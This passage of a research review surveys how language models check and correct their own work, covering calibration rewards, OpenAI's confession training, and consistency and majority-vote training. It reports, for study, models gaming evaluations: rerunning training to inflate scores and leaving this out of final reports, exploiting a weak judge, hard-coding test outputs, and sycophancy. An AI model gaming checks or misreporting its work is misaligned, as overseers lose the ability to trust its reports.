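The planted errors are also easier to catch than real ones. Tsui collected errors that models had made and missed, then presented the same errors as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may lack the knowledge to catch the rest, or may find those errors hard to see, and a cue to look again won't fix either problem.

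Some models do recover from errors in their own text. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and found that even models not trained as reasoners could notice them and continue correctly. This fits with Tsui's result, since a model with a blind spot of 64.5% still makes about a third of the corrections in its own text that it would make in a user's.

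A related weakness affects models that monitor their own actions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate an action as safer and more correct when they attribute it to themselves, particularly if they have just taken it.

Reinforcement learning gives today's reasoning models much more practice at correction, because it rewards them for ending with the right answer however they get there. They do much of their correcting before they reply, which Stav and colleagues suggest is one reason Gemini Pro gained less from a separate review than weaker models did. But models don't always direct this effort where it would help most. *First Try Matters* (2025) located the first candidate answer in each chain of reasoning and examined what the model did afterwards. On sets of maths problems, models went back over their answers more often when the problems were easy than when they were hard.

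### Agents that review their own work

AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, have more to check than a single answer. They can run tests and read error messages, so much of their correction relies on outside feedback. But they still have to decide whether the work is good enough to hand over, often without a test that can tell them.

Models tend to overestimate their chance of succeeding at a task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, even though the reviewer had more information. The differences were not always statistically significant.

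*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate under all three methods it tested. The paper suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it, which would explain why their assessments after acting can be less informative than their assessments beforehand. More reasoning doesn't seem to reduce this overconfidence. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents overestimated their own scores on average, and the amount of reasoning had virtually no effect on the size of the error.

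Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by telling the agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was right. The same approach can make answers less accurate if the model then revises them based on what it finds. In Huang and colleagues' tests, asking the older model Llama 2 to report any serious problems in its maths answers lowered its accuracy from 62% to 43.5% after one round. Asking it to verify whether each answer was correct lowered accuracy only to 58%. Telling a model to look for errors is useful for deciding what a person should check, but it may be a poor way to get the model to correct its own work.

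Epoch AI, a research group, tests frontier models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

In an earlier round of the tests, a model noticed a problem but misidentified its cause. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra noticed the missing answers but treated them as a key finding about the models' abilities rather than a flaw in its own setup. To find the error, it had to question its experimental design, because the results were accurate and reading them more closely would not have helped.

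Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that require judgement. Mistakes like Astra's matter more as tasks become longer and people check fewer of the steps.

### Training models to state how sure they are

A model that can't correct an error may still be able to flag it. If it assigns a low probability to an answer, a user can check that answer, or the system can pass the question to a tool or a person. The usual requirement is calibration, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

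Calibration alone doesn't show which answers are wrong. In the example of 100 answers with 70 right, a model that assigned 70% confidence to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use those scores to find the 30 wrong answers. Self-correction also requires lower confidence on the wrong answers than on the right ones. The agents in the clarification study had roughly the opposite problem. Their scores were useful for ranking tasks from safer to riskier, but too high to read as probabilities. This problem is easier to fix, because a developer can rescale the scores by comparing them with past results.

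Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make calibration worse. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a wild guess never scores less than an admission of ignorance, and a confident tone costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore had models state a confidence q along with each answer, and rewarded both. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

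c − (q − c)².

The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, its average penalty is 0.30, because it receives the full penalty of 1 whenever it is wrong. If it states 70%, its average penalty is 0.21, the lowest possible. The model therefore does best by stating a confidence that matches how often it is right.

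The method substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. It also outperformed separate classifiers trained to estimate the model's confidence afterwards. This supports part of Pres and colleagues' proposal, which includes calibration among the relations that training could enforce. But c comes from an answer key. Agreement among a model's own responses could replace the key only if it reliably indicates correctness, which is a separate question.

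### Training models to admit their faults

A model sometimes recognises that its work is faulty but leaves this out of its report. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better training technique. Both made little progress, then repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye can't say how far this was intentional, but better error detection would not have changed the reports in either case.

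OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to disclose its own faults. The model writes a second output, called a confession, when a system message asks for one. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubtful judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting a fault.

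In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't count reliably, so it prints "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences as if it had complied. In the confession, it writes that it did not meet the requirement and that the first sentence does not appear to have 12 words.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Because this is a share of all cases, the share of violations that the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about one in 18 if the model broke instructions in 80% of cases, and more than one in five if it broke them in 20%.

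The training doesn't need an answer key because, according to OpenAI, telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a false account that will satisfy the judge. OpenAI adds on its alignment blog that a judge can verify one admitted fault more easily than search a whole answer for every possible fault. Here the model searches for faults and the judge checks the ones it admits, which is another form of the premise that checking is easier than producing.

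An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports the explanation. OpenAI used the judge to reward both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, whose apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Over the same training, its confessions became more honest, and it eventually admitted nearly every violation. Admitting the exploit was apparently the simplest way to earn the reward for confessing.

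The argument doesn't cover a confession that reports no fault. To verify that an answer has no faults, the judge has to search all of it, which is as hard as grading it. A model that learned which faults the judge overlooks could leave them out of its confession and still score well. OpenAI saw little sign of this in its tests and attributes almost all the unreported faults to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise its mistake.

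That pattern also limits how much confessions can help with error correction. They work best when the model had some sign that it was taking a shortcut, as with the false word counts, and worst on honest mistakes, which intrinsic self-correction most needs to find. Confessions could have helped with the reruns that Owen and Bye describe, but probably not with GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own experiment.

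OpenAI presents confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it. A developer could go further by using them as training data and penalising the answers that the model confessed to. But the model would then be penalised for confessing honestly and might learn to confess less, which is why OpenAI keeps the reward for the confession separate from the reward for the answer. It would be safer to ask the model, when it is in use, to redo the part it admitted to getting wrong, and to keep the result out of training. This would work only if the model could do better on a second attempt. In the letter example, it would have to learn to count words, or use a program that can.

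## Does training for agreement make answers more correct, or only more alike?

A developer without an answer key can still check whether a model's answers agree with one another. Consistency training rewards that agreement, so it makes answers more accurate only if the answers that agree tend to be right. They often are, and some methods have used agreement to gain nearly as much accuracy as training with an answer key. But rewarding agreement also strengthens any mistake the model makes regularly.

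### When agreement is a sign of truth

Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times and gets 18 five times, and 20, 24 and 31 once each. The answer is probably 18, because a slip can happen at any step and different slips usually lead to different totals. This reasoning fails if the model has a misconception. If it never converts minutes to hours, it will reach the same wrong total every time.

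A majority vote can therefore go wrong in two ways, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Take a question with two possible answers, and let ρ be the chance that one sample is right. If ρ is above one half, the chance that the majority of m samples is wrong is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

For ρ = 0.7, this limit on the chance that the majority is wrong is about 7% with 33 samples and 0.6% with 65, so taking more samples helps. If ρ is 0.3, the same formula limits the chance that the majority is right, so taking more samples makes a wrong majority more likely. A developer can't tell from the votes alone which case applies, because a wrong answer can also get 70% of the votes.

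An invented example with 100 questions shows how training towards the majority answer can affect accuracy. On 70 of the questions, the model is right in 80% of its samples. On the other 30, it is right in 30% and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. If the training works perfectly, the model becomes always right on the 70 and always wrong on the 30, so its average rises to 70%. That is a gain of 14 points from the first group minus a loss of 9 from the second.

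Training for agreement also removes a warning sign. Before training, a user who asked one of the 30 questions twice would get two different answers 42% of the time. Afterwards, the model repeats its 30 wrong answers as consistently as its 70 right ones, so disagreement no longer reveals the errors.

### Training on the most common answer

An early method of this kind comes from *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). Its title uses "self-consistency" in the older sense of agreement among samples for one question. The model answers each maths problem eight times. If at least half of the answers agree, a response with the most common answer becomes the preferred example and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected example. Training raises the probability of the first relative to the second, with the weight

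w = (V⁺ − V⁻) / k,

where V⁺ and V⁻ are the votes for the two answers and k is the number of responses. In the example above, 18 has five votes and 24 has one, so the weight is 0.5. The model also writes new problems for itself, and the method drops those on which no answer gets enough votes. A second round repeats the process with the updated model.

Prasad and colleagues tried this on Llama-3 8B before any assistant training, and compared it with a similar method that used the answer key.

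| Accuracy | Before | After round one | After round two | Two rounds with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths, one answer | 41.2% | 61.0% | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| Grade-school maths, vote of eight | 51.8% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| Competition maths, one answer | 14.5% | 17.4% | 19.7% | 20.3% |
| Competition maths, vote of eight | 18.2% | 25.7% | 24.6% | 26.9% |

The first round of training did more than teach the model to give its existing majority answers consistently. On grade-school maths, that effect alone would have raised the accuracy of single answers to about 52%, which was the accuracy of the majority vote before training. Some of the gain beyond that may come from learning to set out an answer properly, which a model at this stage often does badly. In the second round, single answers kept improving while the majority votes became slightly less accurate, so by then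 the training was mostly making the answers more alike.

The method worked this well because vote share correlated strongly with accuracy (0.8 across the datasets). Stricter filtering gave better labels but fewer of them. On competition maths, requiring half the votes instead of a tenth cut the training pairs from 6,700 to 1,800 and raised accuracy after one round from 15.4% to 17.4%. Requiring 70% left fewer than 700 pairs, and accuracy fell to 14.8%.

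An already instruction-trained Llama-3 8B raised its accuracy on a set of logic puzzles from 11.6% to 18.1%, overtaking the 70-billion-parameter version at 17.2%. It had trained on the test puzzles, though without their solutions. Most of the gain came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40% to 58%. On hard ones it rose from 0.4% to 2.5% in the first round and then stopped, because voting can't reward a right answer that the model almost never produces.

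### Agreement between different questions

Repeated answers to one question draw on much the same knowledge, but comparing answers to different questions can bring in more reliable knowledge. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that dolphins are fish and a 90% probability that dolphins feed their young milk, and it rules out any fish doing so. If the two judgements are otherwise independent, "not fish, milk" has a weight of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and "fish, no milk" has 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Training on the more likely combination corrects a mistake that a majority vote on the first question would have reinforced. But if the model had given a higher probability to the false statement than to the true one, the same step would have made its answer about milk wrong too.

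Deductive closure training, a method from 2024, applies this idea to facts and what follows from them. Pres and colleagues compare it to a single round of their projection method, which moves a model towards the nearest set of answers that don't contradict each other.

Generator-validator consistency, also from 2024, has the model answer a question and then judge, under a separate prompt, whether that answer is right. The model then trains on the cases where the answer and the verdict agree. RankAlign (2025) is a related method. As in self-correction, the verdict helps only if it draws on information that the answer did not use. If the same false memory produces both, the method keeps the error and trains the model on it.

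### Labelling examples without a key

A more ambitious method looks for agreement across thousands of different examples. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label claims as true or false without giving it any correct labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

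where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part, mutual predictability, is high if the model could have guessed each label from the others. Take the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Labelling both true makes each label easier to predict, because both then fit one idea of harmlessness. The second part counts logical conflicts, such as two different answers to one maths problem that both have the label "correct".

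The search starts from eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model rates most likely given the other labelled examples, and resolves any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. It also keeps some changes that lower the score so that it can recover from early mistakes, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

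Llama models fine-tuned on ICM's labels did almost as well as models fine-tuned on the true labels, scoring 77.0% against 78.1% at judging maths solutions and 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, so a model that had only learned popular opinion would do badly on it. For choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, training on ICM's labels led to 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for labels from human workers.

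Most of ICM's success seems to come from mutual predictability, which draws on concepts the model learned from its pretraining text, and little from logical consistency. An earlier method that relied on logical consistency alone scored only 67%, 63% and 53% on these three tasks, since many features other than truth can satisfy such simple rules. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes a related theoretical argument. It treats coherence as a pull towards what the pretrained model already expects, and calls the full training process semi-supervised even though the coherence step uses no labels.

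The logical rules still matter because they block a degenerate solution in which every example has the same label, making each label easy to predict from the others. Without the rules, the search almost always reached this solution on the helpfulness task.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They paired poems and counted whichever one mentioned the sun as better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to this preference. The method can find a standard the model already has, but not one that only the developer has in mind, so someone has to check which standard it found.

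The largest experiment used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses for a reward model, which was then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code, where right and wrong are clearest. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure agreement with that model's standards and are weaker evidence of correctness than the tests with known answers.

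Later work suggests that the standard tests are too easy. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) built datasets with features more noticeable than truth, unbalanced numbers of true and false examples, or questions that have no factual answer. The noticeable features misled all the prompting and probing methods tested, and unbalanced data misled some of them. Many methods were also overconfident on questions about values. In a hypothetical dataset where half of the answers are formal and half are chatty, a method could label answers by tone instead of truth. Those labels would be coherent and easy to predict, so nobody could detect the error from the score without an answer key.

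### Ignoring cues that should not matter

Some errors arise only when something in the prompt biases the model's answer. Bias-augmented consistency training, introduced in 2024, targets these errors. Irpan and colleagues used it to train a model to repeat its original answer after a user had expressed an opinion.

Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training, which tries to produce the same effect inside the network. The method records the activations at every layer as the model reads the prompt without the cue, then trains the model to bring its activations on the prompt with the cue closer to those fixed values. The model learns to process the question as if the cue were absent, without being given a target output.

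Both methods can also work against jailbreaks. If a model refuses a harmful request when asked plainly but complies when the request is part of a role-play, training can teach it to refuse in the role-play too. Irpan and colleagues found that consistency training helps against both jailbreaks and sycophancy. In Turpin and colleagues' work on reward hacking, it also taught Llama 3.1 8B to ignore cues, until a later reward favoured following them. However, Africa and Mani (2026) found in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that models deliberately trained to have a fault often became more sycophantic after consistency training.

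Reducing sycophancy doesn't always raise accuracy. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when the user offers no opinion, 50% when the user suggests a wrong answer and 95% when the user suggests the right one. If training makes the model ignore the suggestion completely, all three figures become 80%. Average accuracy then rises from 72.5% to 80% if users' suggestions are right half the time, but falls from 86% to 80% if they are right 80% of the time. The training lowers accuracy whenever more than two-thirds of suggestions are right.

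The training may still be worthwhile in the second case. A user who is already right can use the model's agreement as a check only if the model would have objected to a wrong answer. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this benefit, so an evaluation should report separately how the model responds to right and wrong suggestions.

### How majority-vote rewards can improve the majority

Reinforcement learning can reward agreement continuously instead of in one or two rounds. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common answer among the model's samples, and 0 otherwise. The model trains on the same questions it has to answer, without their solutions.

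The trained model can become more accurate than the majority vote it started from. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a TTRL run that raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's majority-vote accuracy on competition maths from 66.4% to 85.2%. The example of 100 questions can't produce this result, because it treats each question separately and never changes a wrong majority.

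A real model uses the same weights for every question. Wilson and colleagues found that, with practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question, and the rest came from others in the batch. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

On this account, the effect of errors depends on whether they push the update in a common direction. If a batch becomes four times as large, the useful signal its questions share becomes about four times as strong, while unrelated errors only double. Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the correct rewards and measuring how closely the update kept its original direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The figure stayed at about 1 when they reversed about 20% at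 random, but fell to 0.29 when they selected the same share by a rule based on response length.

The improvement carried over to new problems. In a short run with Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest test problems at the start, and it was right on 13 of those after 20 steps. Training with the answer key still did better. Across all 500 test problems, training with voting raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 points but the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6, while training with the key raised them by 26.2 and 9.9. So voting taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably but did much less to make that answer right.

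### What happens when the training continues

Longer runs often end badly. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why a majority answer tends to take over. If p is the probability of that answer, the best response to the reward is to raise it to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 70% goes to 86%, then 95%, then 98%. Actual training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, that a majority reward drives the model's most likely answer towards certainty even if it is wrong.

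Training for agreement can also make accuracy collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of maths problems, rewarding it when its answers to the same question agreed. On two of the sets, the model roughly matched the best results of training with the answer key. On the third, which had more than 17,000 hard problems, accuracy on new tests rose for 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which earned the full reward because its samples for each question agreed perfectly.

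He and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with five rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence. They tuned the training for stability, but even with the best settings it collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports failures during long training in every model tested except one built for maths.

Collapse on this scale and the finding that wrong votes cancel out probably reflect different stages of the same process. Errors that all the questions share don't cancel, and giving every question the same answer is such an error. Wilson and colleagues stopped after 20 steps, and over the nine steps they compared, the errors were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

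Training on more problems can make the model less stable. In He and colleagues' tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed stable for 600 steps when it trained on 128 problems or fewer, but collapsed with 512 or more. On a small set, the model soon agrees with itself on every problem, so the reward no longer distinguishes between its responses and the model largely stops changing. On a large set, it keeps encountering problems on which its answers disagree, and it can easily make them agree by giving the same answer to everything. The method is therefore safer for adapting a model to a short test than for general training.

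Whether and when training collapses also depends on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a small Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model did not collapse during the run. Models that collapsed later also tended to gain more from training with an answer key, so He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a test of a model's potential that takes little compute.

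Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies. The simplest was to stop training at the peak, which they could find with a validation set of 1% of the data. That set needs correct answers, so this method still requires some outside checking. Taking the majority answers from the original model and never updating them also kept training stable, with similar accuracy. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably, and those problems can be selected by vote share without knowing the correct answers.

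Other remedies make the reward more selective. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and separately marks some answers as wrong, but it still accepts an error that the model makes consistently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool, which can overturn a wrong answer before its share of the vote grows. Because the tool brings in outside feedback, it can catch even consistent errors.

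A model can also check its own work when checking is easy. He and colleagues trained small Qwen models on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The model proposed an expression, judged whether it was right, and was rewarded according to that judgement. Around step 200 the judgements became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them, but they then recovered, and the model's real success rate kept rising. For a version with prior instruction training, that rate rose from just over 60% to above 80%. This is still a consistency reward, since the answer has to match the model's own verdict, but the verdict depends on arithmetic rather than on how common the answer is. The result fits the earlier evidence that models correct themselves best on problems whose answers are easy to check.

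### Does better explanation lead to better correction?

These methods improve answers without asking the model to describe itself. Pres and colleagues also expect self-explanation to help with error correction, but they did not test whether it does.

For a direct test, researchers could train one copy of a model on accurate explanations of its answers and another copy on the same explanations shuffled between questions. Both copies would then review their answers without an answer key, and the researchers would count the errors each one fixed and the correct answers it changed to wrong ones. If learning to explain its answers accurately helps a model correct its errors, the first copy should do better even when both start with equally accurate answers.

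Existing results show that agreement and correctness do not always improve together. A model trained by Hase and Potts wrote that a comment in a physics question seemed wrong, but still chose the option the comment marked. The models that Turpin and colleagues trained to acknowledge cues still followed them almost every time. In the Self-CTRL experiments, a simpler method that never used a stated rule improved refusals about as much as training the model to follow its own rules.

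The closest positive evidence concerns models' explanations of problems rather than of themselves. In *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2025) had models write out their reasoning, then tested that reasoning with follow-up questions. They filtered out reasoning that often led to wrong answers and trained the models on preferences drawn from the results. On three sets of questions, this improved the models' reasoning more than earlier self-training methods did. Better reasoning can therefore make good training material, but the method judged reasoning by whether the answers were correct, which requires an answer key.

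The link between accurate self-explanation and self-correction is most plausible for errors that a cue causes. If a model accurately reports that a professor's opinion swayed its answer, a program can delete the opinion and ask again, and the model may already be able to answer correctly without it. A misconception is harder to correct this way, because a model that fails to convert minutes to hours could describe every step it took without identifying the mistake. An experiment could separate the two cases by having a model name what influenced each wrong answer, removing that influence, and counting how many new answers are right.

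## Can consistency training make a model's faults harder to remove?

Training a model to agree with itself tends to strengthen whatever it usually does, and that could include its faults. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by giving models faults and then training them for consistency. Some faults became rarer and others more common. They did not try to remove the faults afterwards, so they did not test whether the training had made them harder to remove. Their paper is titled *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, but the conference's website lists it as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*, which fits the results better.

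### Four implanted faults

Africa and Mani experimented on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on examples of one fault and measured how often the fault appeared. They then applied a consistency method and measured again.

For reward hacking, the model learned to exploit how a test awards marks, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. For emergent misalignment, it learned to give risky financial advice and was then tested for harmful behaviour in general. For spurious correlation, it learned from restaurant reviews to treat any mention of "ambiance" as a sign of a good rating. For sycophancy, it was given about 20 maths problems in which a user proposed the right answer and the assistant confirmed it. In the test, users proposed wrong answers, such as 8 instead of 6 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18.

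Five of the seven methods build new training answers from the faulty model's own output. Self-Confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Diverse-Decoding generates three answers by different procedures and uses a separate ranking model to select one. Multi-View Consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. Self-Refinement has the model revise a draft, and Self-Rewarding has it attach a score to its answer. The other two methods, bias-augmented and activation consistency training, teach a model to treat a prompt with a cue as if the cue were absent.

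| Fault | Average rate before | Runs that reduced it | Mean change, five answer-building methods | Mean change, bias-augmented | Mean change, activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 63% of 175 | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 72% of 160 | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 50% of 173 | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 25% of 174 | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

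(Changes are in percentage points. The means for the five methods leave out the 70-billion-parameter models.)

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly fell, although the five answer-building methods reduced emergent misalignment by less than two points on average. Spurious correlation had no consistent trend. Sycophancy rarely fell, and its average rate rose.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. The text gives a total of 602 runs, but the tables add up to 682, apparently because the text has 80 runs for the two cue methods together and the tables have 80 for each. The paper also gives two average falls in reward hacking from Diverse-Decoding, 27.7 points and 21.5 points. The 27.7-point average covers about 25 runs on models of up to 20 billion parameters, and reward hacking fell in 80% of them. The 21.5-point average covers 27 runs, and reward hacking fell in 74% of them. It probably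 covers the same runs plus the two on 70-billion-parameter models, in which case reward hacking rose by an average of about 56 points in those two.

### How strong is the evidence on sycophancy?

The 25% figure overstates how often sycophancy got worse, because the 75% of runs that failed to reduce it include some that left the rate unchanged.

The average rise in sycophancy also comes mostly from one model. Under the five answer-building methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no assistant training, and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The average rise across all five models was 4.2 points, so the other three averaged a rise of less than one point. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects against this effect. They add that developers often start from untuned models and may apply consistency training before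 instruction tuning.

The large changes under the two cue methods have a different problem. After this training, the models averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, an academic exam where guessing scores 25%. A model that has lost most of its abilities may stop hacking tests because it can no longer do much. It may also look more sycophantic, because the sycophancy test's judge had to decide whether the model agreed with the user or corrected the mistake, and a model that can't find the right answer can't give a correction. The paper's exam averages by method and by model don't match, so the extent of the damage is uncertain. Irpan and colleagues found no such loss with the same two methods.

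### When choosing the best answer strengthens a fault

Several consistency methods generate a few answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a condition under which this makes a fault more common. For a given prompt, let S be an answer's score and let

η(s) = P(the answer shows the fault | S = s).

If η never falls as s rises, increasing k from 1 never makes the highest-scoring of k independent answers less likely to show the fault. If η never rises as s rises, increasing k never makes the fault more likely.

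The proof uses the fact that the best of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. If one answer scores at or below some level with probability F, all k answers do so with probability Fᵏ, which is smaller. So if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have the fault, choosing the best-scoring of the k answers makes the fault more common.

Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 80% of the high-scoring answers are flattering but only 40% of the low-scoring ones are. A single answer is then flattering 60% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of three answers raises this to 7/8 × 80% + 1/8 × 40% = 75%, because the chance that at least one of the three scores high is 7/8. If the two rates were swapped, the same selection would reduce flattery from 60% to 45%.

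Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula that doesn't require the fault to become steadily more or less common as scores rise. Let g be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, and let U be the share of possible answers whose reward is no higher than this one's. Choosing the best of N answers changes the rate of endorsement by

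N · Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹).

When N is large, Uᴺ⁻¹ is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the result depends on how many of those are sycophantic. A reward that gives honest answers higher scores on average can still increase sycophancy if the few highest-scoring answers are sycophantic.

### Why selection explains little of the result

Africa and Mani found that scores were only weakly related to the faults. When they sorted answers into ten groups by score, the fault rate in most cases varied by less than 10 points between groups. For Diverse-Decoding and reward hacking in the largest instruction-tuned model, it ranged from 47% to 56%. If the rate changes steadily over that range, choosing the best of three answers would shift it by only about 2.5 points. That is far too little to explain a fall of 27.7 points, though it isn't negligible compared with the average rise of 4.2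 points in sycophancy.

The main exception was reward hacking in the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama, where the highest-scoring answers showed the fault least often. Africa and Mani treat this as a sign that selection would strengthen the fault, but under their proposition, selection should weaken it. Reward hacking did fall in that model, by 14.9 points on average.

They also varied the number of answers to choose from, testing reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B. Even with only one answer, and so nothing to select, the fault fell by between 14.6% and 22.0% under the three methods they tested. Generating more answers seldom helped, and Diverse-Decoding with two or four answers made the fault more common. The sizes of these changes are hard to interpret. The appendix gives a starting rate of 22.78% for this experiment, although reward hacking averages 76.1% elsewhere, and the fall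 reported for a related test, 39.0% from the same starting rate, is too large to be in percentage points.

A control experiment used plain self-training to separate the effect of selection from the effect of training on the model's own answers. The model trained on its most probable response to each prompt, with no scoring or filtering. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and emergent misalignment by 0.8, so those faults can fall without selection. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points, whereas it rose by 4.2 to 7.8 points under four of the five answer-building methods.

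Africa and Mani conclude that self-training itself weakens some faults, while scoring, filtering or revising answers contributes to sycophancy. The second conclusion is less secure because, in direct comparisons with plain self-training, only Multi-View Consistency increased sycophancy by a statistically significant amount. Some methods also sampled their answers more randomly than the control did, which could explain part of the difference.

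As the main cause, they propose a shift in the overall distribution of training answers, which they define as

E[KL(Q ‖ P)],

where P is the distribution of the faulty model's ordinary answers and Q is the distribution of the answers it trains on. Training answers can differ from the model's usual output in style and content even when nobody has selected among them. But this number measures only how far the answers have moved, and a shift of the same size could make a fault either more or less common. Africa and Mani present it as a hypothesis and leave a full causal account open.

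### Brittle and stable faults

Africa and Mani explain the direction of the effect by distinguishing brittle faults, which vary from one answer to the next, from stable ones. The sycophantic models gave nearly the same validation and praise each time. The reward-hacking models used many tricks, such as repeating a question to raise a count or guessing the test cases.

Whether training for agreement reduces cheating could depend on how varied the cheating is. Suppose a model gives the same honest answer 40% of the time and cheats in six different ways, each 10% of the time. The honest answer is the most common, so the training favours it. If all the cheating took the same form, the training would favour cheating. This explanation fits the falls in reward hacking, but it doesn't explain why plain self-training left sycophancy almost unchanged, since that method also trains on the model's most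 probable answer.

Africa and Mani measured this variation by comparing training answers from an 8-billion-parameter model with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. By KL divergence, the answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The comparison is indirect, because it measures how much two models differ, not how much one model varies. The tasks also differ, since a sycophantic model has fewer ways to confirm a sum than a reward-hacking model has to cheat on a programming test.

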